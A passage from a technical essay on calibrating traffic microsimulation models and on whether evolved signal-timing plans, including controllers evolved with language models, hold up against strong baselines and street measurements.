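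Their procedure has nine steps. The engineer chooses a measure of performance, collects field data, identifies the parameters to adjust, designs the sample and runs the simulations. The engineer then fits an equation that relates the parameters to the simulated result, uses it to find promising parameter sets, and evaluates those sets in the simulator. Finally, the engineer validates the chosen set with newly collected data. Park and Won later developed this work into a handbook for Virginia's transportation research council.

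The optimiser's curse affects calibration as well as signal timing. An engineer who tries a hundred parameter sets and keeps the one closest to the survey tends to pick one that fits the survey's random errors or had lucky simulation runs. Running each set more times reduces the effect of luck in the simulation, and the Department for Transport suggests at least ten runs as a starting point. It also tells modellers not to select favourable random seeds.

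Running the simulation more times doesn't reduce errors in the survey, so the engineer needs data from outside it. For microsimulation, the department recommends calibrating on inputs such as entry flows, junction counts and signal timings, then validating on an independent dataset, such as journey times, exit flows and saturation flows. The engineer can use data from another day to check whether the model has fitted the peculiarities of the survey day. But if the signals ran the same plan on both days, this doesn't test whether the model can predict the effect of changing the plan. To test that, the engineer would need measurements from before and after a retiming, as researchers collected in Chicago.

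### The British acceptance rules

The best-known acceptance rules use the GEH statistic, named after Geoffrey E. Havers. It compares a modelled hourly flow M with a counted hourly flow C:

GEH = √(2 × (M − C)² ÷ (M + C))

GEH is a compromise between percentage error and absolute difference. A percentage alone would overstate an error of 10 vehicles in a flow of 20, and a difference alone would treat an error of 100 vehicles the same on a side street and a motorway. Under TAG Unit M3.1, part of the British government's Transport Analysis Guidance, GEH should be below 5 for more than 85 percent of the flows compared. Modelled journey times should be within 15 percent of the surveyed time, or within one minute if that is higher, on more than 85 percent of routes.

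The current edition dates from May 2026. Its main text concerns assignment models, which estimate the routes drivers take through a large network and represent average conditions, often over an hour. Planners use these models to assess new roads. A 15 percent error in the flow on one street may not matter much for that purpose, but it can matter a great deal for signal timing.

Suppose the approach with a capacity of 1,050 vehicles an hour carries 1,000 in the model and 850 in the count. The GEH is √(2 × 150² ÷ 1,850) = 4.93, which passes, although the model's flow is 17.6 percent too high. The degree of saturation is 0.95 in the model and 0.81 on the street. With the delay formulas used earlier, a 100-second cycle and a saturation flow of 1,800 vehicles an hour, average delay would be 38 seconds in the model, almost two-thirds higher than the 23 seconds on the street.

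TAG also has a simpler flow test. The modelled flow may differ from the count by up to 100 vehicles an hour for counts under 700, 15 percent for counts from 700 to 2,700, and 400 vehicles an hour for higher counts. For assignment models, a flow that passes either test is satisfactory. The table gives the highest modelled flow that passes each test.

| Counted flow per hour | Highest flow with GEH below 5 | Highest flow under the simpler test |
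|---|---|---|
| 60 | 105 (75% too high) | 160 (167% too high) |
| 200 | 277 (39% too high) | 300 (50% too high) |
| 850 | 1,002 (18% too high) | 977 (15% too high) |
| 3,000 | 3,280 (9% too high) | 3,400 (13% too high) |

Both tests are loosest, in percentage terms, for small flows. A small flow may be a left turn with its own phase and a short lane. With a 100-second cycle, a counted flow of 60 vehicles an hour is fewer than two per cycle, while a modelled flow of 105 is about three. If the lane holds two cars, the third car in the model blocks through traffic in a typical cycle, and a search for better timings would give the turn green time it doesn't need.

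An appendix to the same guidance sets stricter rules for microsimulation. All flows entering the network should be within 5 percent of the counts. At least 85 percent of turning movements should pass the GEH test, and at least 85 percent should pass the simpler test. The flow of 1,000 against 850 would fail the simpler test. The model could still pass, because 6 of 40 movements may miss the limit, and all six could be at the most important intersection. The Department for Transport says modellers also tend to keep every GEH below 10 and should explain any shortfall.

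Some surveys are too imprecise to test a model against the 5 percent rule. The Department for Transport advises that data cannot show whether a model meets an acceptance limit if their sampling error is larger than that limit. So a one-day manual count with a margin of ±10 percent can't confirm that a modelled entry flow is within 5 percent, and a long automatic count is only just precise enough to do so.

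Journey times in a microsimulation should be within both 15 percent and 60 seconds of the surveyed times, not just within the looser limit. The difference is large on short routes. Suppose a drive takes 200 seconds, including 55 seconds of delay at signals. A model that left out the signals would predict 145 seconds and still pass the looser rule, because its error would be less than 60 seconds. The stricter rule allows an error of 30 seconds, which is still more than half the signal delay and far more than the 5 or 6 seconds that a 10 percent cut in delay would save.

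The appendix also describes saturation flow data as essential for validating capacity at the stop line, but it sets no numerical limit. It refers modellers to Transport for London, whose modelling guidance covers the subject. For an engineer tuning signals, a saturation flow check is probably the most useful addition, because the flow tests can miss errors in saturation flow.

### The American guidelines of 2004 and 2019

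American practice started from similar rules. Before 2004, analysts often had only vehicle counts from some of the larger roads. According to FHWA, they borrowed their idea of calibration from travel forecasting and tried to match average counts. FHWA's 2004 guidelines kept the average day as the target. Their criteria include GEH limits, visual checks of queues and bottlenecks, and simulated journey times within 15 percent or one minute of observed times, whichever is higher.

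States have adapted these criteria. In Texas, TxDOT recommends a GEH below 3 on state roads and at all entries and exits, and below 5 on at least 85 percent of local road segments. But it calculates GEH from flows per lane, which makes the test easier to pass on roads with more lanes. If the 1,000 modelled and 850 counted vehicles were spread over three lanes, the GEH would fall from 4.93 to 2.85 and meet the stricter limit, even though the percentage error would be the same.

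Noblis' *TAT Volume III* (2019 update) aimed to eliminate subjective criteria. It also replaced the average day with a range of travel conditions, because an average day may never have occurred. If a crash blocks a lane on Monday and traffic flows freely on Tuesday, the average of the two days has a mild jam with no cause, and an engineer would have to distort the model to reproduce it. The analyst instead sorts days into groups with similar demand, weather and incidents, then calibrates to each group's representative day, the real day closest to the group's average.

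The model must then pass four tests for each measure, such as travel time on a route:

- At least 95 percent of the simulated values, usually one for every 15 minutes, lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the representative day's values. The standard deviation comes from the variation between days in the group. With fewer than 20 intervals, one value may fall outside.
- Two-thirds of the values lie within one standard deviation, including those for two of the most congested intervals.
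- The average absolute error is no larger than the average difference between the representative day and the other days in its group.
- The average error, with overestimates and underestimates cancelling out, is no more than a third of that difference.

TxDOT's *Calibration Criteria Calculations Example* applies the calibration criteria to afternoon travel times on a southbound route. From 24 days with similar conditions, it selects day 9, which differed from the group's average by 4.2 percent. All 12 simulated times fall inside the wide band and 8 fall inside the narrow one, so the model passes both band tests. But its travel times are too long in 11 of the 12 intervals, and over the whole afternoon they average 26 seconds too long. The model therefore fails the test for systematic error, and the analyst has to adjust the parameters.

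The same model would meet the British limits for journey times, which are 60 seconds and 15 percent. In its worst hour, from 4 to 5 p.m., it is 48 seconds, or 13 percent, too slow. The 2019 rules are stricter here because they include a check for errors that are all in the same direction. They are more lenient on roads where traffic varies a lot from day to day, because the bands widen with the variation. A city that only needs to rank plans may tolerate a systematic error, as long as it is the same for every plan.

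| Rules | Flow | Travel time | Field data to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, assignment models | GEH below 5 or simpler flow test, over 85% of cases | Within 15%, or 1 minute if higher, on over 85% of routes | Average conditions |
| UK, microsimulation | Entries within 5%; at least 85% of turns pass each flow test | Within 15% and 60 seconds | Surveys, with separate data for validation |
| FHWA 2004, as used in Texas | GEH below 3 on state roads, below 5 on at least 85% of local segments | Within 15%, or 1 minute if higher | Average day |
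| FHWA 2019 | Four tests based on variation between days | The same four tests | One representative day for each type of conditions |

The 2019 guidelines also use a single simulation run to judge calibration, on the grounds that runs with different random seeds differ much less than real days do. That may be true for many road networks, but it is less convincing at busy signals. Under the evolved Chicago plan, the standard deviation of delay between runs was 14 percent of the average delay. An engineer who adjusts parameters until one run fits may be fitting them to that run's random variation.

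The new method also needs far more data. TxDOT recommends at least 100 days of data for sorting days into groups. A city retiming a few intersections is unlikely to have turning counts for that many days, though it may have GPS travel times. TxDOT still allows the 2004 rules on projects that don't need FHWA's approval.

### What a good fit leaves open

Matching traffic counts is a weak test of a signal model, because as long as a signal can serve all the traffic that arrives, the hourly flow doesn't depend on how long vehicles wait. In the earlier example with 810 arrivals an hour, the wrong saturation flow made the delay estimate wrong by 15 seconds, but nearly all 810 vehicles would still get through within the hour, so the GEH would be close to zero. Only a survey of saturation flow, queues, delay or travel time could reveal the error.

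Several different sets of parameters may still fit those surveys. In a simple driver rule, the space between moving cars is a fixed standstill gap plus a time gap multiplied by speed. If cars are 4.5 metres long and cross the stop line at 10 metres per second, one crosses every 2 seconds with either a standstill gap of 1.5 metres and a time gap of 1.4 seconds, or a standstill gap of 3.5 metres and a time gap of 1.2 seconds. Both sets give a saturation flow of 1,800 vehicles an hour, and similar delays while queues are short.

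The two versions of the model differ in how much road a queue takes up. A queue of 12 cars is 72 metres long with the smaller standstill gap and 96 metres with the larger one. If the block is 140 metres long, neither queue reaches the intersection behind. If a new plan with a longer red produces queues of 20 cars, they take up 120 metres in one version, which still fits, and 160 metres in the other, which blocks the intersection. The engineer can't tell which forecast is right from counts and saturation flows collected under the old plan, but could by measuring a few stationary queues, provided that the surveyor and the software define a queue in the same way.

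Models that agree closely on existing conditions can also produce very different forecasts. Bloomberg, Swenson and Haldors compared six simulation programs in 2003 and found that the programs' predicted freeway speeds differed by 13 percent for existing conditions and 69 percent for future conditions. Because the comparison involved freeways and future traffic, it doesn't show how much the programs would disagree about a retimed signal.

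Britain's Department for Transport says that a model that meets its validation standards may be unfit for a particular purpose, and that one that misses some of them may still be usable. It forbids validation reports from arguing that a model must be fit for purpose because it has met the standards, and it warns modellers not to treat the limits as targets. An engineer can often bring the simulated counts closer to the observed ones by altering the traffic entering the network, but this doesn't correct any error in capacity and may add a new error in demand.

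The department recommends sensitivity tests, which check whether a conclusion holds under reasonable changes to the model, for the parts of a model that are both weak and relevant to the decision. For signal timing, an engineer could keep several parameter sets that fit the survey about equally well and run every candidate plan under each. If plan B beats plan A under all of them, uncertainty about those parameters is no reason to doubt the ranking. If the order changes, as it might between the two standstill gaps, the engineer knows what to measure next. This method takes several times as many runs and can't detect an error that all the parameter sets share.

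### The case for calibrating anyway

Default parameters are still not a good alternative to calibration, because they describe drivers in general, or the drivers the simulator's developers had data on, and local drivers may behave quite differently. Park and Qi (2005) tested calibrated parameters, default parameters and an engineer's best guesses in Vissim against several days of field data from an actuated signal in Virginia. The results were representative of street conditions with the calibrated parameters, but differed significantly from the field data with the other two sets. The study shows that calibration corrected the simulated level of performance at one intersection under its existing signal settings, but it did not test a new plan.

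Correcting the level can also improve the choice of plan. In the earlier example of two approaches sharing a cycle, a survey at the slower stop line would have corrected both the forecast and the split, whereas a single network-wide adjustment to following distance would have left the split even. Calibration helps most when it corrects an error that affects some approaches more than others, and the only way to find such an error is to measure every approach separately.

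Vehicle trajectories could settle some of the questions that counts leave open. A trajectory records one vehicle's position from moment to moment, using, for example, overhead video or data from the vehicle itself. It shows how much space a driver leaves when stationary and how that gap grows with speed, so it would distinguish between the two parameter sets that gave the same saturation flow. It also shows where drivers change lanes and how much time each one loses waiting, braking and accelerating. FHWA has proposed a calibration procedure that uses trajectories and libraries of parameters for different conditions. Its stated aim is to put less weight on fitting past conditions and more on accurate prediction.

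Other researchers are trying to make calibration fast enough to repeat as traffic changes. *Transport Predictive Solution* (2026), from the Western Australian research centre PATREC, concerns AI-assisted calibration of a simulation meant to predict traffic in real time. Frequent recalibration would help when demand changes after a signal plan is installed. Unlike a one-off calibration, it would also give engineers a regular record of forecasts to compare with the traffic that followed.

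Trajectories recorded under the old plan still reflect the queues that plan produced. They can show how drivers follow one another, which probably changes little when the timings change. They contain much less information about how drivers behave at a blocked intersection if it has rarely been blocked, or about which drivers will switch to a street once it becomes faster.

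## Evolved timing plans tested only in simulators

In many studies of evolved timing plans, researchers use an evolutionary algorithm to tune a plan in a simulator's model of the streets, then measure its savings in the same model. The reductions in delay they report range from zero to over 40 percent. Much of that variation comes from the plan they chose for comparison, and some comes from the simulator.

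### The nine-intersection search in Chicago

In the Chicago study by Rouphail and colleagues, for example, observers counted vehicles and pedestrians at nine signalised intersections in the weekday morning and evening peaks, and recorded the buses, road layout and existing signal timings. The researchers entered these data into the microsimulator CORSIM but kept many of its default values for driver behaviour. As a check, they compared the longest northbound and southbound queues observed at one intersection with the longest queues in 100 simulated runs, and found them consistent.

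The genetic algorithm encoded each plan's 22 settings as a string of ones and zeros. It started with 25 random plans and scored each on a single CORSIM run. For each new generation, it combined digits from pairs of plans, mostly the better ones, and occasionally changed a digit at random. The search took 625 runs over 25 generations and covered a tiny sample of the possible plans. With a 70-second cycle, the seven offsets alone can be set to whole seconds in about 8 trillion ways.

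The score was the total time vehicles spent queueing, with a penalty for any street whose longest queue exceeded a limit based on the signal's capacity. Rouphail and colleagues credit the penalty with preventing long queues anywhere in the network. By contrast, the plan they obtained from the macroscopic program TRANSYT-7F seemed to favour north-south traffic on Western Avenue over traffic on the cross streets.

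The first searches limited the splits only by the minimum greens that pedestrians need to cross. They converged badly and apparently found nothing better than the existing plan. The researchers then kept each split within 0.15 of the value given by a rule that the British engineer F. V. Webster recommended in 1958, which equalises the degree of saturation of competing movements. With this restriction, average delay fell from 32 seconds per vehicle to 15, an improvement that owed as much to Webster's rule as to evolution.

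The table gives the averages of 100 fresh CORSIM runs for each plan. Delay is in seconds per vehicle and queue time in vehicle-hours.

| Plan | Morning delay | Morning queue time | Evening delay | Evening queue time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | 27.8 | 232 | 29.8 | 299 |
| Best TRANSYT-7F plan | 33.1 | 304 | 26.5 | 378 |
| Evolved | 19.5 | 130 | 16.4 | 116 |

Rouphail and colleagues reported delay 30 to 44 percent lower than under the existing plan (the evening averages in the table give 45). The fresh runs remove the effect of lucky random seeds but not of errors in the model. The researchers wrote that the ultimate test had to be a field evaluation and were planning one on a similar network in Chicago.

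Whether the TRANSYT plan did better than the existing plan in the evening also depended on the measure. It reduced delay but increased queue time. This is possible because CORSIM's delay figure, unlike queue time, leaves out vehicles still on a street at the end of a run.

### When two models disagree

Whether the evolved plan beats the TRANSYT plan depends on which model scores them. Park and colleagues, the same three researchers, ran a version of the search without the penalty and scored the result in both programs. The table shows average delay in seconds per vehicle.

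| Plan | CORSIM, morning | CORSIM, evening | TRANSYT-7F, morning | TRANSYT-7F, evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRANSYT-7F plan | 21.5 | 23.6 | 22.0 | 33.4 |
| Evolved plan | 15.6 | 14.4 | 24.5 | 39.2 |

Each method produced less delay than the other in its own model. The evolved plan had 27 to 39 percent less delay than the TRANSYT plan in CORSIM, but 11 to 17 percent more in TRANSYT-7F. The two comparisons used slightly different TRANSYT strategies, because the researchers chose the one that did best in each program.

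Park and colleagues call the difference in TRANSYT-7F marginal and trust CORSIM more because it includes random variation in traffic. CORSIM's evening runs under the TRANSYT plan support their view. The median number of vehicles served was 40,099 but the average was only 35,900, so traffic must have come close to gridlock in some runs, which a model of average flows can easily miss. But how often CORSIM produces near-gridlock depends on how readily simulated drivers enter a blocked intersection, and the researchers had left that setting at its default in the nine-signal model.

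They also varied the traffic entering the network by up to 15 percent in either direction, in 204 combinations. The evolved plan had less queue time than the TRANSYT plan in about 95 percent of the morning cases and in all the evening ones. This is good evidence that the advantage doesn't depend on one set of traffic counts. The advantage could still depend on how CORSIM models drivers, because the simulated drivers followed the same rules in every run.

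Two releases of the same simulator may give different delay estimates for the same plan. Both Chicago papers report results for a TRANSYT plan with a 65-second cycle, produced by the same optimisation strategy. Its morning delay is 21.5 seconds in CORSIM 4.2 and 33.1 seconds in CORSIM 4.32. If the plan and the traffic were otherwise the same, as seems likely, the software update changed the estimate by more than 11 seconds. That is larger than the morning delay reduction of about 8 seconds reported for the evolved plan over the existing one.

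Stevanovic and Martin (2008), in *Assessment of the Suitability of Microsimulation as a Tool*, examined this kind of disagreement on a real arterial road with 12 signals. They optimised the timings macroscopically for a range of traffic demands and types of control, then ran them in microsimulation, where they sometimes performed worse than unoptimised timings. Stevanovic and Martin conclude that engineers can't always rely on microsimulation to evaluate macroscopic plans. But the plans may really have been poor, in which case the microsimulation results were correct. The Chicago morning results, in which the best of 12 TRANSYT strategies did worse than the existing plan, fit either explanation, and only measurements on the street could show which is right.

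### No gain over the engineers' plan on Route 50

Park and Schneeberger got a very different result in Virginia, in a report dated November 2002 and published in 2003. They modelled 12 signals on Route 50 in Fairfax, where the state transportation department had updated the timing plan in April 2001. They calibrated Vissim against travel times from a single day, then ran five plans 100 times each. The plans from Synchro, TRANSYT-7F and the genetic algorithm all kept the cycle length and splits of the department's current plan. The genetic algorithm worked directly with Vissim and adjusted only the offsets of nine signals.

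| Plan | Travel time along Route 50 (seconds) | Delay across the network (seconds per vehicle) |
|---|---|---|
| Department's former plan | 625.9 | 248.0 |
| Department's current plan | 518.9 | 157.2 |
| Synchro | 512.3 | 156.7 |
| TRANSYT-7F | 555.6 | 174.6 |
| Genetic algorithm | 520.1 | 245.5 |

None of the three optimised plans significantly improved on the current one. The genetic algorithm's plan matched it along Route 50 but caused 56 percent more delay across the network. The algorithm had minimised only the travel time of vehicles driving the length of Route 50, so it did not account for delays to other vehicles. When Park and Schneeberger watched some of the simulations, they saw left-turning vehicles occasionally overflow their lane and block through traffic.

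The Synchro and TRANSYT-7F plans came from other simulators, but the genetic algorithm tuned its plan in Vissim, where the plans were compared, so its plan should have had an advantage. It still didn't beat the engineers' plan, which is more surprising than the result for the other two.

Noise in the search may explain part of this. The standard deviation of travel time between runs was about 70 seconds. Even in the longer of two searches, the algorithm scored each plan on the average of eight runs, which has a standard error of about 25 seconds. The current, Synchro and genetic plans differed by less than 8 seconds, so the algorithm could hardly have distinguished between plans of that quality. A larger search might have found something better.

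The 100 final runs allow a more precise comparison, with a 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between the genetic and current plans that runs from a saving of about 18 seconds to a loss of about 21 seconds. A small gain is possible, but even in the model a saving of more than about 3.5 percent is unlikely, which is far below the Chicago improvement.

### How much of a gain reflects a weak baseline?

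On Route 50, the genetic algorithm's plan cuts travel time by 17 percent compared with the department's former plan, but not at all compared with the current one. If Park and Schneeberger had run the study just before the department updated its plan, they could have reported a large success for evolutionary optimisation, even though a conventional retiming would have achieved the same travel time with far less delay.

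The strength of the Chicago baseline is harder to judge, because Rouphail and colleagues measured the existing timings but do not report when engineers had last updated them. The existing plan used two cycle lengths, 65 and 85 seconds, so signals in one group could not keep a fixed offset from those in the other. The evolved plan gave all nine signals a common cycle, which a conventional retiming might also have done. The common cycle can't be the whole explanation, because the TRANSYT plan had one too and did worse in the morning. But the study lacks a comparison with a plan that experienced engineers had recently adjusted for those streets.

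A weak baseline can also exaggerate the benefits of more expensive systems. Rouphail and colleagues point out that researchers mostly estimated the benefits of advanced signal control against a TRANSYT-7F plan, which they treated as the best that ordinary timing could do. If a better fixed-time plan exists, it could provide some of those benefits without the purchase of an advanced system.

The choice of program for the baseline plan also matters. Park and Schneeberger cite a 2001 study by X. K. Yang of nine signals in Lawrence, Kansas, in which Synchro's timings brought a great improvement in CORSIM but TRANSYT-7F's did not perform well. An evolved plan would probably have shown a larger gain there over TRANSYT-7F's plan than over Synchro's.

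### Sixteen signals and a cancelled installation

In *Application of the Stochastic Optimization Method in Optimizing Traffic Signal Control Settings*, Park and Lee (2008) planned to run the missing street test with Virginia's transportation department. They would evolve a timing plan for 16 actuated signals on a six-mile section of Route 50, install it, and measure traffic before and after.

The researchers first calibrated Vissim separately for midday and the evening peak. Seven cars with GPS recorded travel times, and they tried 200 sets of driver parameters for each period. At midday, the model they chose gave an average westbound travel time of 725 seconds, compared with 752 on the road and 846 with Vissim's default parameters.

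A genetic algorithm failed to find an optimal plan in more than 20 days of computing. Park and Lee replaced it with another evolutionary method, the "shuffled frog-leaping" algorithm. It divides the candidate plans into groups and, in each group, creates a new plan from the best and the worst. The new plan replaces the worst one if it scores better; otherwise, a random plan does. The algorithm then regroups the plans and repeats the process. Park and Lee also split the work among several computers. In one test, using five machines cut the time for 50 simulation runs from 71 minutes to 15.

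The search set the offsets, the minimum and maximum greens, and the time by which an arriving vehicle extends a green. Synchro does not explicitly optimise all of the detector-related settings. The search scored plans by total travel time across the network, including side streets. Park and Lee compared the resulting plan with Synchro's plan and with the department's own. The department's engineers had started from Synchro and then made extensive changes based on simulation and on watching the traffic.

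| Plan for comparison | Cut in total travel time, midday | Cut in total travel time, evening peak |
|---|---|---|
| Synchro | 7.5% | 8.8% |
| Department's plan before July 2008 | 3.5% | 2.1% |
| Department's plan from July 2008 | 1.1% | Not simulated |

The saving shrank with each better baseline. The department's engineers had already achieved most of the improvement over Synchro by hand. The last row describes a different plan, which Park and Lee evolved for updated traffic.

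The evolved plan cut travel times along Route 50 by 2 to 18 percent compared with the department's older plan. The midday figures are not entirely consistent, since the evolved plan's westbound travel time is 563 seconds in a table but 635 in a graph.

In July 2008 the department installed a new plan of its own that split the corridor into two groups of signals, with cycles of 160 and 140 seconds. The evolved plan used a single 150-second cycle for all 16 signals. Because of this mismatch, a tight schedule and an office move, Park and Lee dropped the field trial and instead compared the department's new plan with their newly evolved one in Vissim.

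The evolved plan reduced average delay from 142 seconds per vehicle to 139, or about 2 percent. Westbound trips fell from 686 seconds to 637, but eastbound trips rose from 660 to 707. The reduction in delay was statistically significant over 50 runs of each plan, so luck with the random seeds is unlikely to explain it, but a small, consistent error in the model could.

Park and Lee also estimated that the simulated saving was worth at least about $80,000 a year, compared with a cost of $56,000 for retiming 16 signals. That lower estimate rests on a 1 percent difference at midday and on an evening saving that they interpolated rather than simulated.

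### Can four drives confirm a 2 percent gain?

To support the comparison, Park and Lee checked the model against trips driven on 27 August 2008, when the department's new plan was in operation. Two cars with GPS recorded travel times for four midday trips in each direction. The confidence intervals below are calculated from those times and assume that the trips were independent and their times roughly normally distributed. For four trips, the interval is the average plus or minus 3.18 times the standard deviation divided by √4.

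| | Westbound (seconds) | Eastbound (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Trips | 548, 766, 580, 612 | 879, 592, 822, 637 |
| Average | 626.5 | 732.5 |
| Standard deviation | 97 | 139 |
| 95% confidence interval for the average | 473 to 780 | 511 to 954 |
| Vissim's prediction for the department's plan, then in use | 686 | 660 |
| Vissim's prediction for the evolved plan, never installed | 637 | 707 |

The average travel time is uncertain by about 25 percent westbound and 30 percent eastbound. A 2 percent difference between plans would be 13 to 15 seconds. If trips vary as much as these did, an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference would require roughly a thousand trips under each plan. The four trips can't even distinguish the two plans' predicted times along the corridor, which differ by nearly 50 seconds in each direction.

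In both directions, the measured average is closer to the model's prediction for the evolved plan, which was not running, than to its prediction for the plan in use. With so few trips, this could easily be due to chance, but the check still gives little support to the model's forecasts for either plan.

Park and Lee write that all the measured times fell within the range Vissim predicted, and conclude that the calibrated model can predict field performance accurately. Their claim about the range is doubtful for eastbound trips. One eastbound car took 879 seconds, while the labelled scale on their histogram of simulated eastbound trips ends at 850. The bars may continue slightly past the last label, but 879 seconds is 3.7 standard deviations above the simulated average, using the model's standard deviation of 60 seconds. Another eastbound trip, at 822 seconds, is 2.7 standard deviations above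 it. Real eastbound travel times also varied more than twice as much as simulated ones, so the model may have made traffic look more predictable than it was.

All four westbound trips fall within the simulated range, but the scale there runs from 500 to 1,100 seconds, so almost any ordinary trip would have fallen within it. Even a precise match would have supported only the simulated travel time under the department's plan, not the predicted saving.

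### Control programs evolved with language models

Recent studies evolve computer code instead of a list of numbers. A large language model rewrites part of a short control program, a simulator scores the new version, and the search builds on the better versions. The finished program runs without the language model. Evolving code lets the search change a controller's logic, but researchers still have to choose a simulator and a baseline.

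*EvolveSignal* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) evolved a program based on Webster's method for fixed-time signals and tested it in the SUMO microsimulator, at one invented intersection with three patterns of heavy traffic. After 300 rounds, the best program cut average delay by 20.1 percent, from 91.8 to 73.3 seconds, and the number of stops by 47.1 percent.

The largest part of the improvement came from raising the maximum cycle length from 130 to 240 seconds. When Wang and colleagues put the old limit back into the evolved program, delay rose to 89.3 seconds and most of the gain disappeared. Webster's formula shows why the limit mattered:

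Cycle length = (1.5 × L + 5) ÷ (1 − Y)

L is the time lost between phases in each cycle, and Y is the sum of the busiest movements' flows, each divided by its saturation flow. At this intersection L is 16 seconds and Y is between 0.865 and 0.872, so Webster's formula gives cycles of about 215 to 227 seconds. The starting program capped cycles at 130 seconds. It also left right-turning vehicles out of its calculation, an omission the evolved program corrected. The 20 percent gain is therefore over a restricted and incomplete version of Webster's method. Wang and colleagues say they did not aim to compare their program with every alternative.

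Longer cycles might also work less well in a real network, where spillback can block the next intersection. The Transportation Research Board's *Field Deployment and Testing of Enhanced Fixed- and Actuated-Traffic Signal Control Systems* cites earlier work in which Webster's formula gave cycles nearly three times longer than optimal under congestion. That seems to conflict with the benefit of longer cycles in SUMO, but both findings are reasons not to use Webster's method as the only baseline for a congested intersection.

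*EvoSignal* (2026) presents a similar search for policies that choose a phase every 30 seconds based on current traffic. It covers five traffic scenarios, all simulated in CityFlow, on road networks from the Chinese cities of Jinan and Hangzhou. One baseline is max-pressure control, a simple rule that gives green to the phase with the largest difference between upstream and downstream queues. The table shows average travel times in seconds for one scenario from each city.

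| Controller | Jinan | Hangzhou |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of phase | 597.6 | 621.1 |
| Fixed-time | 481.8 | 616.0 |
| Max-pressure | 281.6 | 325.3 |
| Evolved program | 277.7 | 315.4 |

The evolved program cuts travel time by 42 percent in Jinan and 49 percent in Hangzhou compared with the fixed-time plan, and by 1.4 and 3.0 percent compared with max-pressure. The Hangzhou fixed-time plan is hardly better than choosing phases at random, so a large gain over it is weak evidence that the program performs well.

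The result also depends on the measure. In each scenario, the program's waiting time was 17 to 49 percent lower than that of the best of 12 other controllers, but four of those controllers had shorter travel times in the Jinan scenario above. A second program, evolved with more weight on travel time and queues, beat all 12 on travel time, queue length and waiting time in that scenario. Without any changes, it also ranked in the top two on each measure in the other four scenarios, including those in Hangzhou. This is evidence that its rules work with other street layouts and traffic demands, but not that they would work in another simulator, because every test used CityFlow.

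In *SignalClaw*, Lei, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used SUMO to evolve programs for a grid of 16 intersections. In routine traffic, their program's average delay was within 3 to 10 percent of the best method's in each scenario. Emergency vehicles were delayed 11 to 19 seconds, compared with 42 to 72 under max-pressure, but only the evolved system had a detector for them.

Lei and colleagues tested this explanation. They gave the same detector to a simple controller that normally used max-pressure but switched to green for any approaching emergency vehicle. It cut emergency delay to less than 1 second in two scenarios, compared with 14.7 and 11.2 seconds for the evolved program. The evolved program disrupted other traffic less, with average delays of 11.5 and 12.3 seconds, compared with 14.8 and 17.2 for the simple controller. The simple controller is the more informative baseline because it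 separates the value of the evolved rules from that of the extra information. SUMO supplies that information directly, while a city would need equipment to detect the vehicles.

None of these three studies tested its evolved programs on the street, but other signal-timing research does include street tests. Jerome, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a real-world implementation of an optimisation method in *Automatic Signal Retiming for Large Scale Networks with Vehicle Trajectory Data*, as part of work for Michigan's transportation department. The Transportation Research Board describes a project that includes a one-week installation of optimised timings in Virginia, with laser sensors tracking traffic up to 150 metres from the intersection.

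### Using results from a single simulator

A plan that performs best in the simulator used to tune it is better under that model's assumptions about drivers, queues and demand, but not necessarily on the road. Simulation can still screen out bad plans, such as one that blocks turning lanes.

A failure in such a test can be more informative than a win, because the search selects plans that suit its own simulator. If the chosen plan still can't beat the engineers' current timings in that simulator, a city has little reason to install it. The failure is less informative if the search was too noisy to find good plans, a problem that more runs per plan could fix.

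Before paying for a field trial, a city could ask for two further comparisons: one with the plan its engineers would otherwise install, and one in a simulator that wasn't used to tune the evolved plan. If the evolved plan does better in both, a trial is more likely to be worth the cost, although two simulators can share the same wrong assumptions about how drivers behave.

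## A forecast checked on the street: the Chicago signal network

In 2000, Sacks, Rouphail and colleagues calibrated the CORSIM simulator on a network of Chicago streets under one timing plan, forecast traffic under another, and measured traffic on the streets once the new plan was running. Three of the four researchers had also carried out the evolutionary search on nine Chicago signals. They describe the forecast test in *Statistically-Based Validation of Computer Simulation Models in Traffic Operations and Management* (2000). A revised version, with comments from other researchers and a reply, appeared in the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Journal of Transportation and Statistics* (2002).

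Neither version names the designer of the new plan or mentions an evolutionary search for it. Sacks and colleagues describe optimising a larger network as their eventual goal, so the plan probably didn't come from their own search. The study therefore tests whether CORSIM can forecast the effect of a given plan. A plan that a search picked for its high CORSIM score would be a harder test because of the optimiser's curse.

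### Thirty signals and two days of measurements

The network lies northwest of Chicago's central business district and connects the district to a freeway. It has 30 signalised intersections and 112 one-way links, and about 38,000 vehicles move through it in an hour. Traffic runs mainly south and east in the morning, and north and west in the evening.

The researchers collected the first data on Thursday 25 May 2000, in the morning and afternoon peaks. Observers counted vehicles entering the network, and video cameras covered its inner part. Extracting the numbers from the video cost nearly as much as recording it. The researchers copied the signal timings and bus routes from the field into CORSIM but left most of the simulator's driver parameters at their defaults. They adjusted some of the entry flows by hand because the observers' counts didn't match the video.

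They then ran CORSIM with the May traffic and the new signal settings, and collected the second set of data on 27 September, when the new plan had been running for less than 24 hours. Drivers had had almost no time to change their routes in response, so the comparison nearly isolates the effect of the signals. For the same reason, it can't show whether the forecast would have held a few months later.

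The main outcome was stopped time per stopped vehicle, which is the total time vehicles spend at a standstill on a link divided by the number that stop. Sacks and colleagues preferred travel time in principle but found it too laborious to extract from video. Their measure does not show how many vehicles stop. If 40 vehicles stop for 20 seconds each and a new plan lets 20 of them through without stopping, the measure stays at 20 seconds even though total stopped time halves.

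### Repairs made during calibration

CORSIM's first problem was false gridlock. At two intersections, a blocked turn caused a queue that spilled back and never cleared, because simulated drivers couldn't get around it. Real queues on these streets also spilled back but usually cleared fairly quickly. The researchers added points where vehicles left and re-entered the model, so that traffic bypassed the blockage and the number of vehicles getting through stayed the same.

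The second repair concerned northbound LaSalle Street at Ontario Street, where simulated and measured stop times differed substantially. The researchers had set the free-flow speed, the speed drivers choose when nothing is in their way, to the 30 mph speed limit. The video showed drivers going about 20 mph, and changing the setting to 20 mph removed most of the difference.

The speed repair is easier to defend than the bypass, because the video supports the new value independently of the stop times. The bypass makes the model's output more realistic but doesn't improve how it represents drivers' behavior. FHWA points out that forecasts usually assume that relations established during calibration will still hold under new conditions. A bypass that fits the May plan could hide a real blockage under another plan, or false gridlock could appear at an intersection without one.

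### The forecast and the outcome on five links

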